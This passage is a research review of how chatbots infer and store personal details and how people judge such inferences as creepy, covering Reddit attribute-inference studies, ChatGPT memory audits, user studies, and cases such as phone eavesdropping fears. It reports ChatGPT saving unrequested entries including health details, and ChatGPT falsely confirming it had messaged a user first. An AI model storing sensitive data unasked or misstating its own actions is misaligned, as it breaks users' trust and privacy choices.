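*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this ability. The researchers gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each writer, such as age, income and relationship status. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work.

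An answer counted as "right" if it matched the researchers' own, which they reached by reading the same comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They filled in 1,184 of a possible 4,160 facts, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether any of them were true. The 85% therefore covers details that a patient human reader could also find, and the main change by 2023 was that finding them cost less money.

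Later studies suggest the same thing. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* had GPT-4 rate its confidence in each guess about a Reddit user.

In that 2025 paper, the guesses matched human judgment 85% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and every time at the highest. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a test of a model on 240 synthetic conversations. The model's first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic details and 74.6% of mental health details. But the speakers often stated their age or marital status outright, so the model didn't have to infer some of these details.

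*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) comes closer to a chatbot user's situation. The researchers analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated them and given their age, gender and country in a survey, so guesses about these traits could be checked. They removed the messages in which their software found people describing themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student, and asked a language model to guess the traits from the remaining messages.

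The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. Two-thirds of the donors were men, so a program that always guessed "male" would have scored about 0.53 for gender.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model, Llama 3.3, tended to classify users who asked technical questions as men and users who wrote fluent English as American. It misclassified half of the women as men, and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users and the age bracket wrong for every user aged 45 or over. Llama 3.3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model would probably score higher, but it's harder to say whether it would rely less on stereotypes.

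These tests show what a model can infer when asked to, not what chatbot companies do. They also don't show how it feels to be the subject of such inferences, because the Reddit users never found out about them.

### What ChatGPT kept

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users exercised their right under the GDPR to get a copy of the data a company holds about them, then gave their copies to the researchers. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of the users.

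Users had asked for only 84 of those entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own. The researchers counted an entry as requested if the message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", so they could have missed someone who wrote "from now on, answer in Italian". But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger count. They searched the histories from the four-country study for similar phrases in four languages, allowing for misspellings, and found that users hadn't asked for over 95% of the entries.

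According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, but the company has trained it not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. Some may have asked ChatGPT to save it, but there were only 84 requests in total, so it's unlikely that all of them did.

Using GPT-4o, Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR. The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so a lawyer could argue that everything stored under a user's account qualifies. The researchers checked a sample of 100 entries for personal data, including special categories such as health. GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' 74% of the time on average, while the annotators' labels matched each other 88%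 of the time.

They also found psychological insights in 52% of the entries. This is less sinister than it sounds, because the category includes any wish, plan, belief, feeling or piece of knowledge. One entry records a user's fear of failure over career decisions, but another records only that someone has learned what a Gantt chart is. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries record desires, such as goals and preferences.

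Most entries stayed close to what people had typed. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what the user said. GPT-4o rated some entries low because they came from uploaded files it couldn't see, so the share of baseless entries is probably below 9%.

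These figures come from an older design of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since announced "Dreaming", a background process that lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations and synthesize ChatGPT's memory state" (quoted in Zaman and Hoque). Researchers could trace each older entry to the message that triggered it. An entry drawn from dozens of conversations may have no such message and may contain more inference. Zaman and Hoque found that even the older entries tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. The 77% could be too high for ChatGPT as it works now.

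### Showing people what their chats reveal

Monteiro and colleagues wanted to know how people feel about inferences rather than stored facts. Chatbots don't normally show users what they have inferred, so the researchers built a tool called the Reflective Layer that makes inferences and displays them. It works like this:

1. The user uploads an exported ChatGPT history. The tool takes up to 100 recent conversations, and up to four of the user's messages from each.
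2. A small language model extracts facts from the messages, such as that the user woke up with a fever again.
3. A stronger model combines the facts into inferences about the user's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. It gives each one a confidence score.
4. The same model estimates how sensitive each inference is, considering whether the user would expect it and whether it could do harm if it got out.
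5. The tool merges duplicates and shows the user the results, linked to the messages behind them.

In one version of the researchers' sick-leave example, the user says she can still hand over some client work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill. On average, it drew 411 inferences about each participant from 208 messages.

The 18 participants explored their results for about 15 minutes. Each chose one inference from each of the six categories, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining one from each. Participants rated 215 inferences in total instead of 216, because one person had only a single inference about relationships.

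The 18 participants were mostly comfortable with the system having made inferences, with an average comfort rating of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they rated their interest at 4.33 and their fear at 1.72 on average, and one compared the results to a journal. Low comfort ratings were uncommon, but 14 participants gave a 1 or 2 for at least one inference.

ChatGPT users in general could be less comfortable than these participants, who were American residents who knew a lot about AI. Fifteen of them used language models every day. They were also willing to upload their chats to a research tool, which the most worried users would presumably refuse to do. The tool showed them its evidence, which an ordinary chatbot usually doesn't do. But the researchers deliberately included sensitive inferences, which should have made participants less comfortable.

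The tool is also separate from ChatGPT, so the study shows what a language model could infer from these conversations but not whether ChatGPT had inferred the same things, stored them or used them.

### When an inference is both surprising and intrusive

Participants also rated whether each inference felt like a violation of their personal boundaries and whether it was unexpected. Monteiro and colleagues call this combination the "creepy corner".

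| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Low on both | 82 | 4.82 |

People accepted intrusive inferences much more easily when they had expected them. This fits McAndrew and Koehnke's theory well, since an intrusive inference suggests a possible threat and surprise adds uncertainty about it. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised this kind of concern, objecting less to the information the system had than to how it could have got it. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

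However, the researchers measured comfort, not creepiness. "Creepy corner" is their name for a region of a graph where comfort was low. Some participants did use the word themselves, including one who said she could put aside being "a little creeped out that it remembers" if the answers were useful enough.

The table also leaves out 98 of the 215 inferences, including any that were surprising but not intrusive, so it can't show how much surprise alone bothers people. In a statistical model that included both ratings, surprise and intrusiveness each predicted lower comfort. But the model didn't include accuracy, and wrong statements about people often surprise them, so mistakes may explain some of the gap between 3.17 and 1.74. The size of that gap is also uncertain because the middle row has only 12 inferences.

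### Wrong about the user, or right about something private

Fifteen of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable were accurate but exposed something they didn't want the system to bring up. One inference, about legal records and gender identity, felt like a violation to the participant, "especially in the current political climate". Another participant didn't want anyone to learn what was new about their unpublished research.

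The other 22 were wrong. The tool attached someone else's name to one participant. Another participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the applicant. It also treated a third participant's one-off request as a habit.

Because far more inferences were accurate than wrong, the rates are more informative than the counts. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate and 15 as neutral, which leaves 34 inaccurate. If the 22 all come from those 34, about 65% of the wrong inferences made people uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones (15 of 166). Discomfort would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7 as a sign that an inference is wrong.

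That is a strong signal compared with anything else measured so far, but the true ratio may be lower because the same people judged both accuracy and comfort, and someone upset by an inference may deny that it's true. The ratio also measures discomfort with inferences that a researcher showed people on a screen, and we don't know how many of them would have complained in ordinary use.

An accurate inference could also go too far. Participants saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the accurate inferences, and 17 of the 18 participants described at least one such overstep. Across all 215 inferences, people tended to be less comfortable with those they considered less useful (a correlation of 0.61). Inferences most often went too far because they came from a part of life that participants didn't associate with the chatbot. One participant who mainly used ChatGPT for work didn't think it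 needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

### Who else would use the inference

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. They were much less comfortable when the use involved anyone other than the chatbot's own company, and inferences about relationships bothered them most.

| Who would use the inference, and for what | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
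|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the other recipients. Similarly, people in the earlier advertising experiments objected to the use of data from other websites. But each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people disliked the recipient or the purpose. They might have rated an advertiser more favorably if it used an inference only to improve the chatbot's answers.

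The figure for action-taking tools is the least reliable because about half of the participants didn't distinguish these tools from advertisers in their reasoning. One participant asked during the survey what "third-party tools" meant.

In a statistical model that accounted for the other ratings, participants who thought an inference was valuable for the system to know were more comfortable with the platform using it, but hardly more comfortable with advertisers using it. A company therefore can't assume that users who enjoy personalised answers would also accept advertisements based on the same inference.

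Participants could object to these uses because the researchers asked about them. The woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation couldn't tell whether the company had also shared the guess with an advertiser, which she would probably mind more than the greeting.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A much larger study from Google DeepMind found no sign that personalisation makes a chatbot creepier. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

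- The control version started afresh every day.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a summary of a long questionnaire that the person had filled in beforehand, covering matters such as work, health, politics and recent life events.

After the last conversation, participants rated how creepy the chatbot was. The memory group's average rating was 0.11 standard deviations lower than the control group's, and the survey group's was 0.04 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

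A figure caption in the paper nevertheless says that memory "reduces perceptions of model creepiness", but the reported test doesn't support that. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for how often people used other chatbots lowers this to about 10%, which is still above the usual cut-off of 5%. Creepiness also wasn't one of the outcomes the researchers registered in advance.

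The result makes a large increase in creepiness unlikely. Given the reported margins of error, memory probably raised it by no more than about 0.04 standard deviations, and the survey by no more than about 0.11. The memory and survey groups also noticed the personalisation, since both rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, which suggests that the result isn't due to people who felt creeped out quitting before the final rating.

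The chatbot had instructions to use only relevant details and to let them shape its suggestions without announcing that it had a summary, which may explain part of the result. If it followed them, it wouldn't have greeted a woman who wanted dinner ideas by mentioning her separation. This tact keeps users comfortable but also makes it harder for them to notice what information the chatbot has about them.

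The conversations also stayed on one subject. A chatbot that remembers Monday's talk about a difficult sister and uses it on Tuesday, in another talk about relationships, is using the information in a similar context. The survey version is harder to explain this way, because participants had filled in the questionnaire as an eligibility check. Using those answers to give relationship advice was a bigger change of purpose, and it still didn't make the chatbot seem creepier. But participants knew they were in a study and may have expected the researchers to use everything they provided.

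On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can seem presumptuous when it appears to know someone too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may be responsible.

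In the conversation logs, the number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group didn't describe its conversations as more intimate. A company that tracked only creepiness ratings would have missed this change. The result was exploratory, and sharing more isn't a harm in itself.

Most importantly, the trial didn't test inference. Akbulut and colleagues say they told the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further. Remembering that a user said she was divorced is different from inferring it from her question about a lease.

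### Being remembered and being figured out

That difference may explain why the two studies' findings seem to conflict. A user who recognises her own words knows where the chatbot got them. If it presents a conclusion she never stated, she has to wonder how it got there and what else it might have concluded. Monteiro and colleagues heard this worry from most of their participants, while people in the DeepMind trial had little reason to have it.

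Whether a chatbot's knowledge feels creepy probably depends on whether the user can see where it came from, which doesn't always match the technical distinction between memory and inference. Someone who has forgotten telling a chatbot about her divorce may feel that it has figured her out when it is only remembering what she said. If she asks for a vegetarian recipe every night, though, she won't be surprised when it infers that she is a vegetarian.

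The studies may not conflict. In both, the typical reaction was mild, and only 23 of 215 inferences fell into the creepy category. The DeepMind participants gave one overall rating after five conversations, which could easily hide a few bad moments. If a tenth of the survey group had each given a rating one point higher because of a single unsettling remark, the group's average would have risen by only 0.1 points, which is within the trial's margin of error.

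The studies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle the matter. One showed people inferences about all parts of their lives and asked about comfort. The other had a chatbot use stated facts discreetly, and asked about creepiness. A better experiment would vary the source of a fact and the way the chatbot uses it, and assign people to the versions at random. For someone who has recently separated, the four versions might be:

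| | The chatbot mentions the separation | The chatbot only uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The user had stated it | "You told me you've just separated, so here are some quick dinners." | It suggests quick dinners for one adult and a child. |
| The chatbot inferred it | "As you're newly separated, here are some quick dinners." | It suggests quick dinners for one adult and a child. |

If people are unsettled by being figured out, the bottom left version should get the highest creepiness ratings. The user can't tell the two versions on the right apart, so her reaction can't depend on which one she sees, even though one uses something she chose to tell the chatbot and the other uses something it covertly inferred.

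### Tracing one remark to its source

For an individual complaint, the investigator can start by searching the user's earlier messages for the fact the chatbot mentioned. If she stated it, showing her the message and its date may explain how the chatbot knew, although she may still object to the chatbot keeping the information. If she didn't, the investigator can check the stored notes next. The five grades that Dash and colleagues used, from directly stated to unsupported, are useful for sorting these notes.

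Suppose the company finds these three notes in the woman's account:

| Stored note | What she had typed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Her child is changing schools | A request for help with a letter about the change | Directly stated |
| She is ending a shared tenancy | A question about how two tenants can split the rest of a lease | Logically inferred |
| She is newly separated | Nothing about a relationship | Weakly supported |

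The third note is true, but it is graded on the evidence for it. If the system draws the same conclusion about someone who is only leaving a flat shared with a friend, it will be wrong, and the ChatGPT users' ratings suggest that this person would be more likely to feel uncomfortable than someone it was right about. The company should therefore look for similar notes in other accounts, with proper privacy safeguards, instead of closing the case because the chatbot guessed correctly.

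If no note mentions a separation, the model probably inferred one while writing its reply. The investigator can test this by changing one note at a time and repeating the request for dinners. If the remark disappears when the lease note is changed to say that she shared the flat with her sister, the model was relying on that note. The investigator needs to run each version several dozen times and use the notes from the day of the complaint, because a background process may have rewritten them since.

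## Checking whether a norm was broken

A company that has traced the chatbot's remark to a note about the woman's lease still has to decide whether the chatbot did anything wrong. People often call something creepy when they mean that it was improper, but philosophers and privacy scholars disagree about whether her unease can settle the question.

### Is the creeps a moral judgment?

In "A Theory of Creepy", a 2014 law journal article (Language Log's *COVID-1984* quotes its opening), Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky argue that technology has changed faster than our norms. People used to know roughly where privacy began, and knew, for example, not to peek through someone's window even if it was open. Now a parent can look up the driving record of the nanny who takes their child to school, which seems responsible. It's less clear whether the parent should also look up the other parents in the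 car pool, or a date who is picking the parent up. Where there is no settled rule, people rely on intuition, and Tene and Polonetsky warn that intuitions about creepiness are subjective and hard to turn into general norms.

If they are right, many complaints about new technology will point to a gap in the norms and not to a breach.

*The Creeps as a Moral Emotion* (Fischer and Fredericks, 2020) argues that getting the creeps about a person means seeing their conduct as insensitive to basic moral considerations, such as other people's wellbeing. The feeling is "fitting", or accurate, when the conduct really is insensitive in this way, and an honest moral mistake isn't enough. For example, the feeling is fitting towards a man who keeps staring at a woman in a bar if he sees her discomfort and doesn't care, or if he cares so little that he never notices it.

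Fischer and Fredericks use three versions of one story to show how much depends on the facts. In each, you are alone in a subway car at night when a stranger sits down right beside you. In the original, you ask the stranger to move, and the stranger grins and asks whether you're uncomfortable. In the second, she apologises and explains that travellers in her small town always keep each other company. In the third, the stranger is hiding from bullies and has told them that you are a family friend. You might get the same jolt each time, but they think feeling creeped out is fitting only in the original, and that in the other two you should stop feeling it once you have heard the explanation.

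On this view, the creeps are accurate only when someone disregards a basic moral norm. Bernstein and Nolan, in *Creeped Out*, disagree. They distinguish what is creepy from what creeps someone out, much as we distinguish a funny joke from one that somebody laughed at. They call something creepy if it tends to creep out people with suitable sensibilities in suitable circumstances. Individual reactions can be mistaken, and two people can differ without either being wrong.

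Bernstein and Nolan also give examples of creepiness and wrongdoing occurring separately. In one, a friend has repeated plastic surgery, and you slowly realise that she is trying to look exactly like Marilyn Monroe. That is creepy, but she isn't breaking any moral norm. In another, a dry cleaner who cheats on his taxes without a second thought is morally insensitive but not creepy.

Fischer and Fredericks could reply that their theory covers only moral creepiness, and that the friend is creepy only in the non-moral way that a lifelike statue is. This might answer the objection, but it doesn't help people who have to read complaints. Users type "that's creepy" for both kinds, and readers can't tell from the word alone which one they mean.

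The theory is also hard to apply to a chatbot because Fischer and Fredericks say that only an agent who can make moral judgments can be morally insensitive. A thermometer is insensitive to air pressure, but it hasn't misjudged anything. People disagree about whether a chatbot can make moral judgments, but its builders certainly can. They either decided that it could use notes about a lease in a reply about dinner, or didn't consider the question. If the woman's reaction is accurate in Fischer and Fredericks's sense, it may be accurate about the builders.

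### The trouble with trusting repugnance

Bioethicists have had a similar argument about disgust. In his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance", Leon Kass opposed human cloning partly because he thought people's revulsion at it expressed wisdom they couldn't fully put into words. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum answered that people have felt just as much revulsion at homosexuality and interracial marriage. People can't tell from disgust alone whether it comes from wisdom or prejudice.

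Kass agreed that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. So he and his critics disagreed about who has to make the case. Kass thought deep revulsion puts that burden on those who want to go ahead, while his critics thought it shouldn't count until someone gives a reason for it.

Creepiness differs somewhat from disgust. Fischer and Fredericks point out that people get the creeps mainly from what others do and seem to be thinking, whereas disgust is typically a response to contamination. But they accept that people sometimes get the creeps about others who have done nothing wrong, so the critics' main objection applies to creepiness too.

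In a 2025 paper, the philosopher James Hutton concedes that emotions are unreliable guides to ethics. But he argues that someone can still form reliable beliefs from them by paying attention to defeaters, which are information that undermines a belief.

Suppose 100 users say that a chatbot creeped them out, and it broke a norm in 40 of these cases. Anyone who took every complaint as proof of a broken norm would be wrong 60% of the time. Now suppose an investigation correctly dismisses 50 of the 60 complaints where no norm was broken and wrongly dismisses 4 of the 40 where one was. Of the 46 complaints left, 36 (78%) involve a broken norm.

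The investigation provided most of the evidence about whether a norm was broken, but nobody can investigate every conversation, and the complaints helped to choose which 100 to look at. Complaints are useful for this as long as their likelihood ratio is above one, meaning that a complaint is more likely when a norm was broken than when none was.

Constellation Research's *The Triumphs and Failings of "The Creepy Test"* recommends a similar approach to privacy policy, in which people use the feeling of creepiness to spot a possible problem and then move quickly to objective criteria. It adds the tactical point that critics become easy to ignore if "creepy" is the worst thing they can say about a practice.

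### Six questions about the remark

A company can check whether a norm was broken by asking six questions about what happened. It should answer them from its records and leave out the complaint, because including it would count the woman's unease twice.

Suppose the company finds the answers in the middle column. The right-hand column gives other answers that would change its verdict.

| Question | What the company finds | What would change the verdict |
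|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot output? | It called her a newly separated parent | It wrote only that parents are busy, and she read the rest into it |
| What data could it reach? | Notes on her earlier requests | She had switched memory off, but the notes were still in use |
| Did she state the fact, or did the system infer it? | The system inferred it | She had stated it in the spring |
| Who received it? | Only she did | An advertiser received it too |
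| For what purpose? | To make a reply about dinner more personal | She had asked for help with life after the separation |
| What had she been told? | That the chatbot remembers useful details | That it draws conclusions about her family, with a clear way to refuse |

The chatbot probably broke a norm on the facts in the middle column, though not a very serious one. The woman had some reason to expect it to remember the lease, but none to expect a conclusion about her relationship in a reply about dinner. The remark didn't help her either, because the chatbot could have suggested quick meals without it. If the chatbot had needed to know about the separation to answer safely or well, the company would have a better defence.

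Some of the alternative answers would almost decide the case by themselves. If she had switched memory off, using the notes would be a violation even if the reply was tactful. But the company should check which setting she changed. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT users manage memory under "Personalization" and choose whether their data is used to improve its models under "Data controls". Someone who changes only the second setting could easily believe she has turned memory off.

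Other answers matter only in combination. If the woman had said she was separated, the remark would still be questionable in a reply she planned to read aloud at work. If the system had inferred the separation, but she had just asked it how to cook for one adult and a child after a break-up, nobody would object to the remark.

The last question needs some care, because users may not take in what a company tells them. A sentence on page 14 of the terms of service doesn't change what people reasonably expect, but a message shown when the chatbot first stores something about a user's family might.

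### Whose expectations count?

The check compares the chatbot's conduct with what people can reasonably expect, and those expectations change. *Customer Intelligence, Privacy, and the "Creepy Factor"* argues that people often get used to a new use of information that turns out to be harmless, and that when they don't, they force companies to back down. For example, Google cancelled its social network Buzz, and Apple changed how its devices stored location data.

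*Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, describes this process as a trap. Each new camera or sensor takes away a little privacy, and people get used to the loss and then resigned to it. Because courts and lawmakers consider people's expectations when deciding what counts as a violation, each intrusion people get used to makes the next one easier to justify.

Both accounts could be right about different products, so a lack of complaints doesn't show whether a norm was broken, as with the tracking apps. Competitors' practices don't show it either, since they may all have weakened the same norm. A better test is to find people who haven't heard about the complaint, describe the flow of information and how it works, and ask whether the company should be allowed to do it. Kim, Barasz and John did something similar with advertising when they had one group judge the practices and another respond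 to the ads. The company should also ask about the alternatives, because people who believe they have no choice may call almost anything acceptable.

### Four ways a complaint can turn out

Once the company has its answers, most complaints about a system that seems to know too much will fit one of four descriptions.

| Outcome | What happened | How it might look in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
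| Real violation | Information moved or was used in a way that broke a norm | The chatbot announced a conclusion that she had no reason to expect |
| Proper but surprising flow | The system used information on terms that she had accepted | She had told it about the separation, turned memory on and forgotten both |
| Coincidence or error | The system didn't have or use the information in the way she suspected | Memory was off, and the chatbot made a lucky guess |
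| Real tracking blamed on the wrong mechanism | The system did use information about her, but got it in another way | She thinks it reads her texts, but it used her earlier requests |

A case can fit more than one row. The woman was wrong to think that the chatbot reads her texts, but right that it had used information about her improperly. A company that checks only whether the chatbot can access her texts will find that it can't and close the case.

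ChatGPT seemed to break a norm in September 2024, when a Reddit user posted a conversation in which it had apparently written first, asking how their first week at high school had gone. The user asked whether it had messaged them first, and it replied that it had. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was responding to a message that hadn't sent properly and appeared blank, and that in such cases it either gave a generic reply or drew on its memory. So ChatGPT hadn't started the conversation, and its claim that it had was false. But if the question about school came from its memory, the user could still ask whether it should have kept that detail.

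### When ChatGPT started using people's names

In April 2025, ChatGPT began addressing some users by names they hadn't mentioned in the conversation. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Creepy Behaviour Irks Users* reported that the chatbot had never been told the names and that one developer called this "insanely creepy".

The users probably hadn't typed their names into the chat, but most had given them to the company. OpenAI's privacy policy from the previous year lists a user's name among the account information it collects, and according to its help pages, ChatGPT takes the name it displays from the user's account. If someone had signed up with a name and left personalisation on, greeting them by that name was surprising but proper, because the company already had the name, the user was the only recipient, and most websites greet their customers the same way.

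This verdict doesn't cover every complaint. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing TechCrunch, reported that some users said ChatGPT used their names even though they had switched off memory and personalisation. If so, this went against their choice, which is much closer to a violation. OpenAI hadn't yet replied to TechCrunch's questions.

In *Stop using my personal name*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, another user wrote that ChatGPT had started putting the name from their billing account into documents and code. People share documents and code, so the name could reach strangers. The user couldn't find a setting to stop this. ChatGPT told them that it couldn't fully disable access to the name, but it may have been wrong, as My AI was about location.

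A user's name can change ChatGPT's answers as well as its greeting, though an OpenAI study found this in only a very small number of situations, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name*. This gives people a better reason to object to the chatbot knowing their name than the greeting alone, even if few of those who complained in 2025 had it in mind.

### Do phones listen to conversations?

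The belief that phones listen to conversations to choose ads is the best-known case of people misunderstanding how real tracking works. For example, two friends talk about tents over lunch, and that evening one of them sees an ad for tents. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* says that new acquaintances ask its author, a lawyer, about this more often than anything else.

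Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence of it in *Panoptispy*. They searched the code of 17,260 Android apps for signs that each one could use the camera or microphone or record the screen. They then ran the 9,100 apps that seemed most likely to leak something. Software pressed buttons and swiped at random in each app, up to 5,000 times in at most 16 minutes, while the researchers recorded everything the app sent over the internet. They also put decoy photos, a video and an audio clip on each phone to see whether any app would take them.

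None of the apps sent any audio. The researchers did find 21 cases of apps sending images or video, and classed 12 of them as leaks. A transmission counted as a leak if it met at least one of four conditions:

- It didn't serve the app's main purpose.
- The app didn't disclose it to the user.
- Similar apps didn't do it.
- The app sent it without encryption.

The 12 leaks can be checked against norms without relying on how anyone felt. Three were transmissions that users would expect but that weren't encrypted. The other nine were unexpected. In five of those, photo-editing apps uploaded pictures that users might have assumed they were editing on the phone. In the other four, apps sent images or video of their own screens.

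The delivery app GoPuff began recording its screen as soon as someone opened it, and sent the video to Appsee, a company that analyses how people use apps. The video could include the user's postcode. An app for a hotel-industry conference sent 45 screenshots to another company, including one of a message to a contact. Android didn't require permission for this kind of recording, so users couldn't refuse it. After researchers contacted GoPuff, it removed Appsee's software and updated its privacy policy.

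A user who suspected GoPuff of secretly recording them through the microphone would have been right that the app was recording them, but it wasn't using the microphone to do it. Turning off the microphone would have made them feel safer without stopping the recording.

### How strong is the evidence against listening?

If the apps had been a random sample and the researchers could never miss a recording, finding none in 9,100 would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 3,000 apps sends audio. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose apps that were more likely to leak, which makes the result more reassuring. But they could have missed recordings, because they didn't study what apps do in the background and their software couldn't log in to apps that required an account. They also tested only Android.

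The search for audio files would also have missed a spying app that turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text. Two voice assistants in the study, Hound and Robin, worked this way. In Northeastern University's *Is your smartphone spying on you?* (2018), one of the researchers said that "not a single app activated the microphone", but the paper supports only the narrower claim that no app appeared to send audio.

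Some apps had used the microphone to track people. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons, signals too high for people to hear. The advertising company Silverpush had developed software that used such signals to work out what people were watching on television. These apps were listening for signals rather than conversations, but that would hardly have reassured their users.

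Chance can also produce a convincing match between an ad and a conversation. Suppose someone sees 100 ads a day, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching something they talked about that day. They will get a match about once every 20 days, and they will remember that ad and forget the other 99. Among 100 million such people, there will be about five million matches every day.

Other matches could come from ordinary tracking. One friend might have searched for tents after lunch, and an advertiser might have inferred that the two know each other, since their phones often use the same Wi-Fi. Camping ads could also have prompted the conversation, if both friends had been seeing them all week.

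### The company that claimed to be listening

Some advertisers have encouraged the belief. From 2023, the American company Cox Media Group sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening". According to IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000*, the company's marketing materials promised to capture "every casual conversation between two consumers" through smart devices. When the sales presentation became public in 2024, it looked like an admission that the company was listening to people's conversations.

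The developer Simon Willison (2026) had suspected at the time that "active listening" was a grand name for ordinary ad targeting, and that the sales team had got carried away with the metaphor. In May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the service didn't use voice data, and that Cox and two smaller marketing firms had been buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, $880,000 of it from Cox, and the FTC made its settlement with Cox final in August, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

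The settlement money will go to the businesses that bought the service, because they paid for eavesdropping and didn't get it. The people on the email lists will get nothing, although companies did trade their details.

The FTC also rejected the three firms' claim that consumers had opted in by accepting their apps' terms of service. It says that clicking through mandatory terms isn't consent to something so invasive, and that the service would have broken the law if it had worked. This standard is useful in the woman's case too. If accepting an app's terms doesn't permit a company to listen in her kitchen, it probably doesn't permit a chatbot company to use conclusions about her marriage however it likes.

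The case shows only that one notorious product didn't listen, but it removes what had looked like the best evidence that advertisers eavesdrop. Together with Pan and colleagues' results, it makes ordinary tracking or coincidence a much better explanation for the tent ad.

### Does a wrong theory make the complaint a false alarm?

On this evidence, the complaint "my phone recorded me" is nearly always a false alarm, but "companies are following me in ways I never agreed to" is often true. An investigator should therefore judge the user's explanation of how it happened separately from whether anyone broke a norm, and record both verdicts.

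However, not every complaint about a listening phone is a successful detection of tracking. Advertisers also track people whose ads don't match their conversations. If people are equally likely to complain whether or not an advertiser has done anything unusual, a complaint isn't evidence of a violation in that particular case, though it may be correct by chance.

Mistakenly blaming the microphone can also do harm. People may cover it but keep sharing their location and contacts, and a company accused of eavesdropping can truthfully deny it without mentioning what it does collect.

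### When people find a person creepy

A mistaken complaint about a person does more harm than one about an app, because the person can lose friends or a job while the app's maker loses some time. People in McAndrew and Koehnke's survey expected creepy strangers to have greasy hair or a mental illness, though neither involves doing anything to anyone.

Fischer and Fredericks discuss autistic and other neuroatypical people, who may miss the signs that someone is uncomfortable. They argue that a person who doesn't notice your discomfort, but would want to stop causing it if they did, isn't morally insensitive, and that anyone who finds that person creepy is mistaken.

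Fischer and Fredericks also consider the objection that feeling creeped out by people treats them as outside the moral community. They reply that you can have the feeling without punishing anyone. That is true if you keep it to yourself, but a complaint is public. Bernstein and Nolan observe that showing you are creeped out signals disapproval and can change how the other person behaves, because few people like being thought of as a creep. Someone who has done nothing wrong has therefore already been partly punished by the time anyone investigates.

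AI products can cause the same reaction. A blind man on a train might wear glasses that use a camera and an AI model to describe his surroundings. He keeps turning his face towards another passenger and muttering, and she reports him to the guard as creepy. He has broken no norm by doing this, since he can't see her and is only talking to his glasses. But she might have a fair complaint about the camera, depending on what it recorded, whether the company kept the images, and who else received them. The guard could remove the man from the train without checking any of this.

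Dismissing such complaints more readily would also harm people. Fischer and Fredericks think that false alarms are often better than misses, especially where one group has long mistreated another. They also think that people who grow up around a kind of mistreatment may not find it creepy. They recommend listening to people who have persistently felt uneasy, particularly members of marginalised groups. They don't recommend believing everyone, because some people are easily creeped out by anyone different from them. Fischer and Fredericks worry that some very privileged women learn to react this way.

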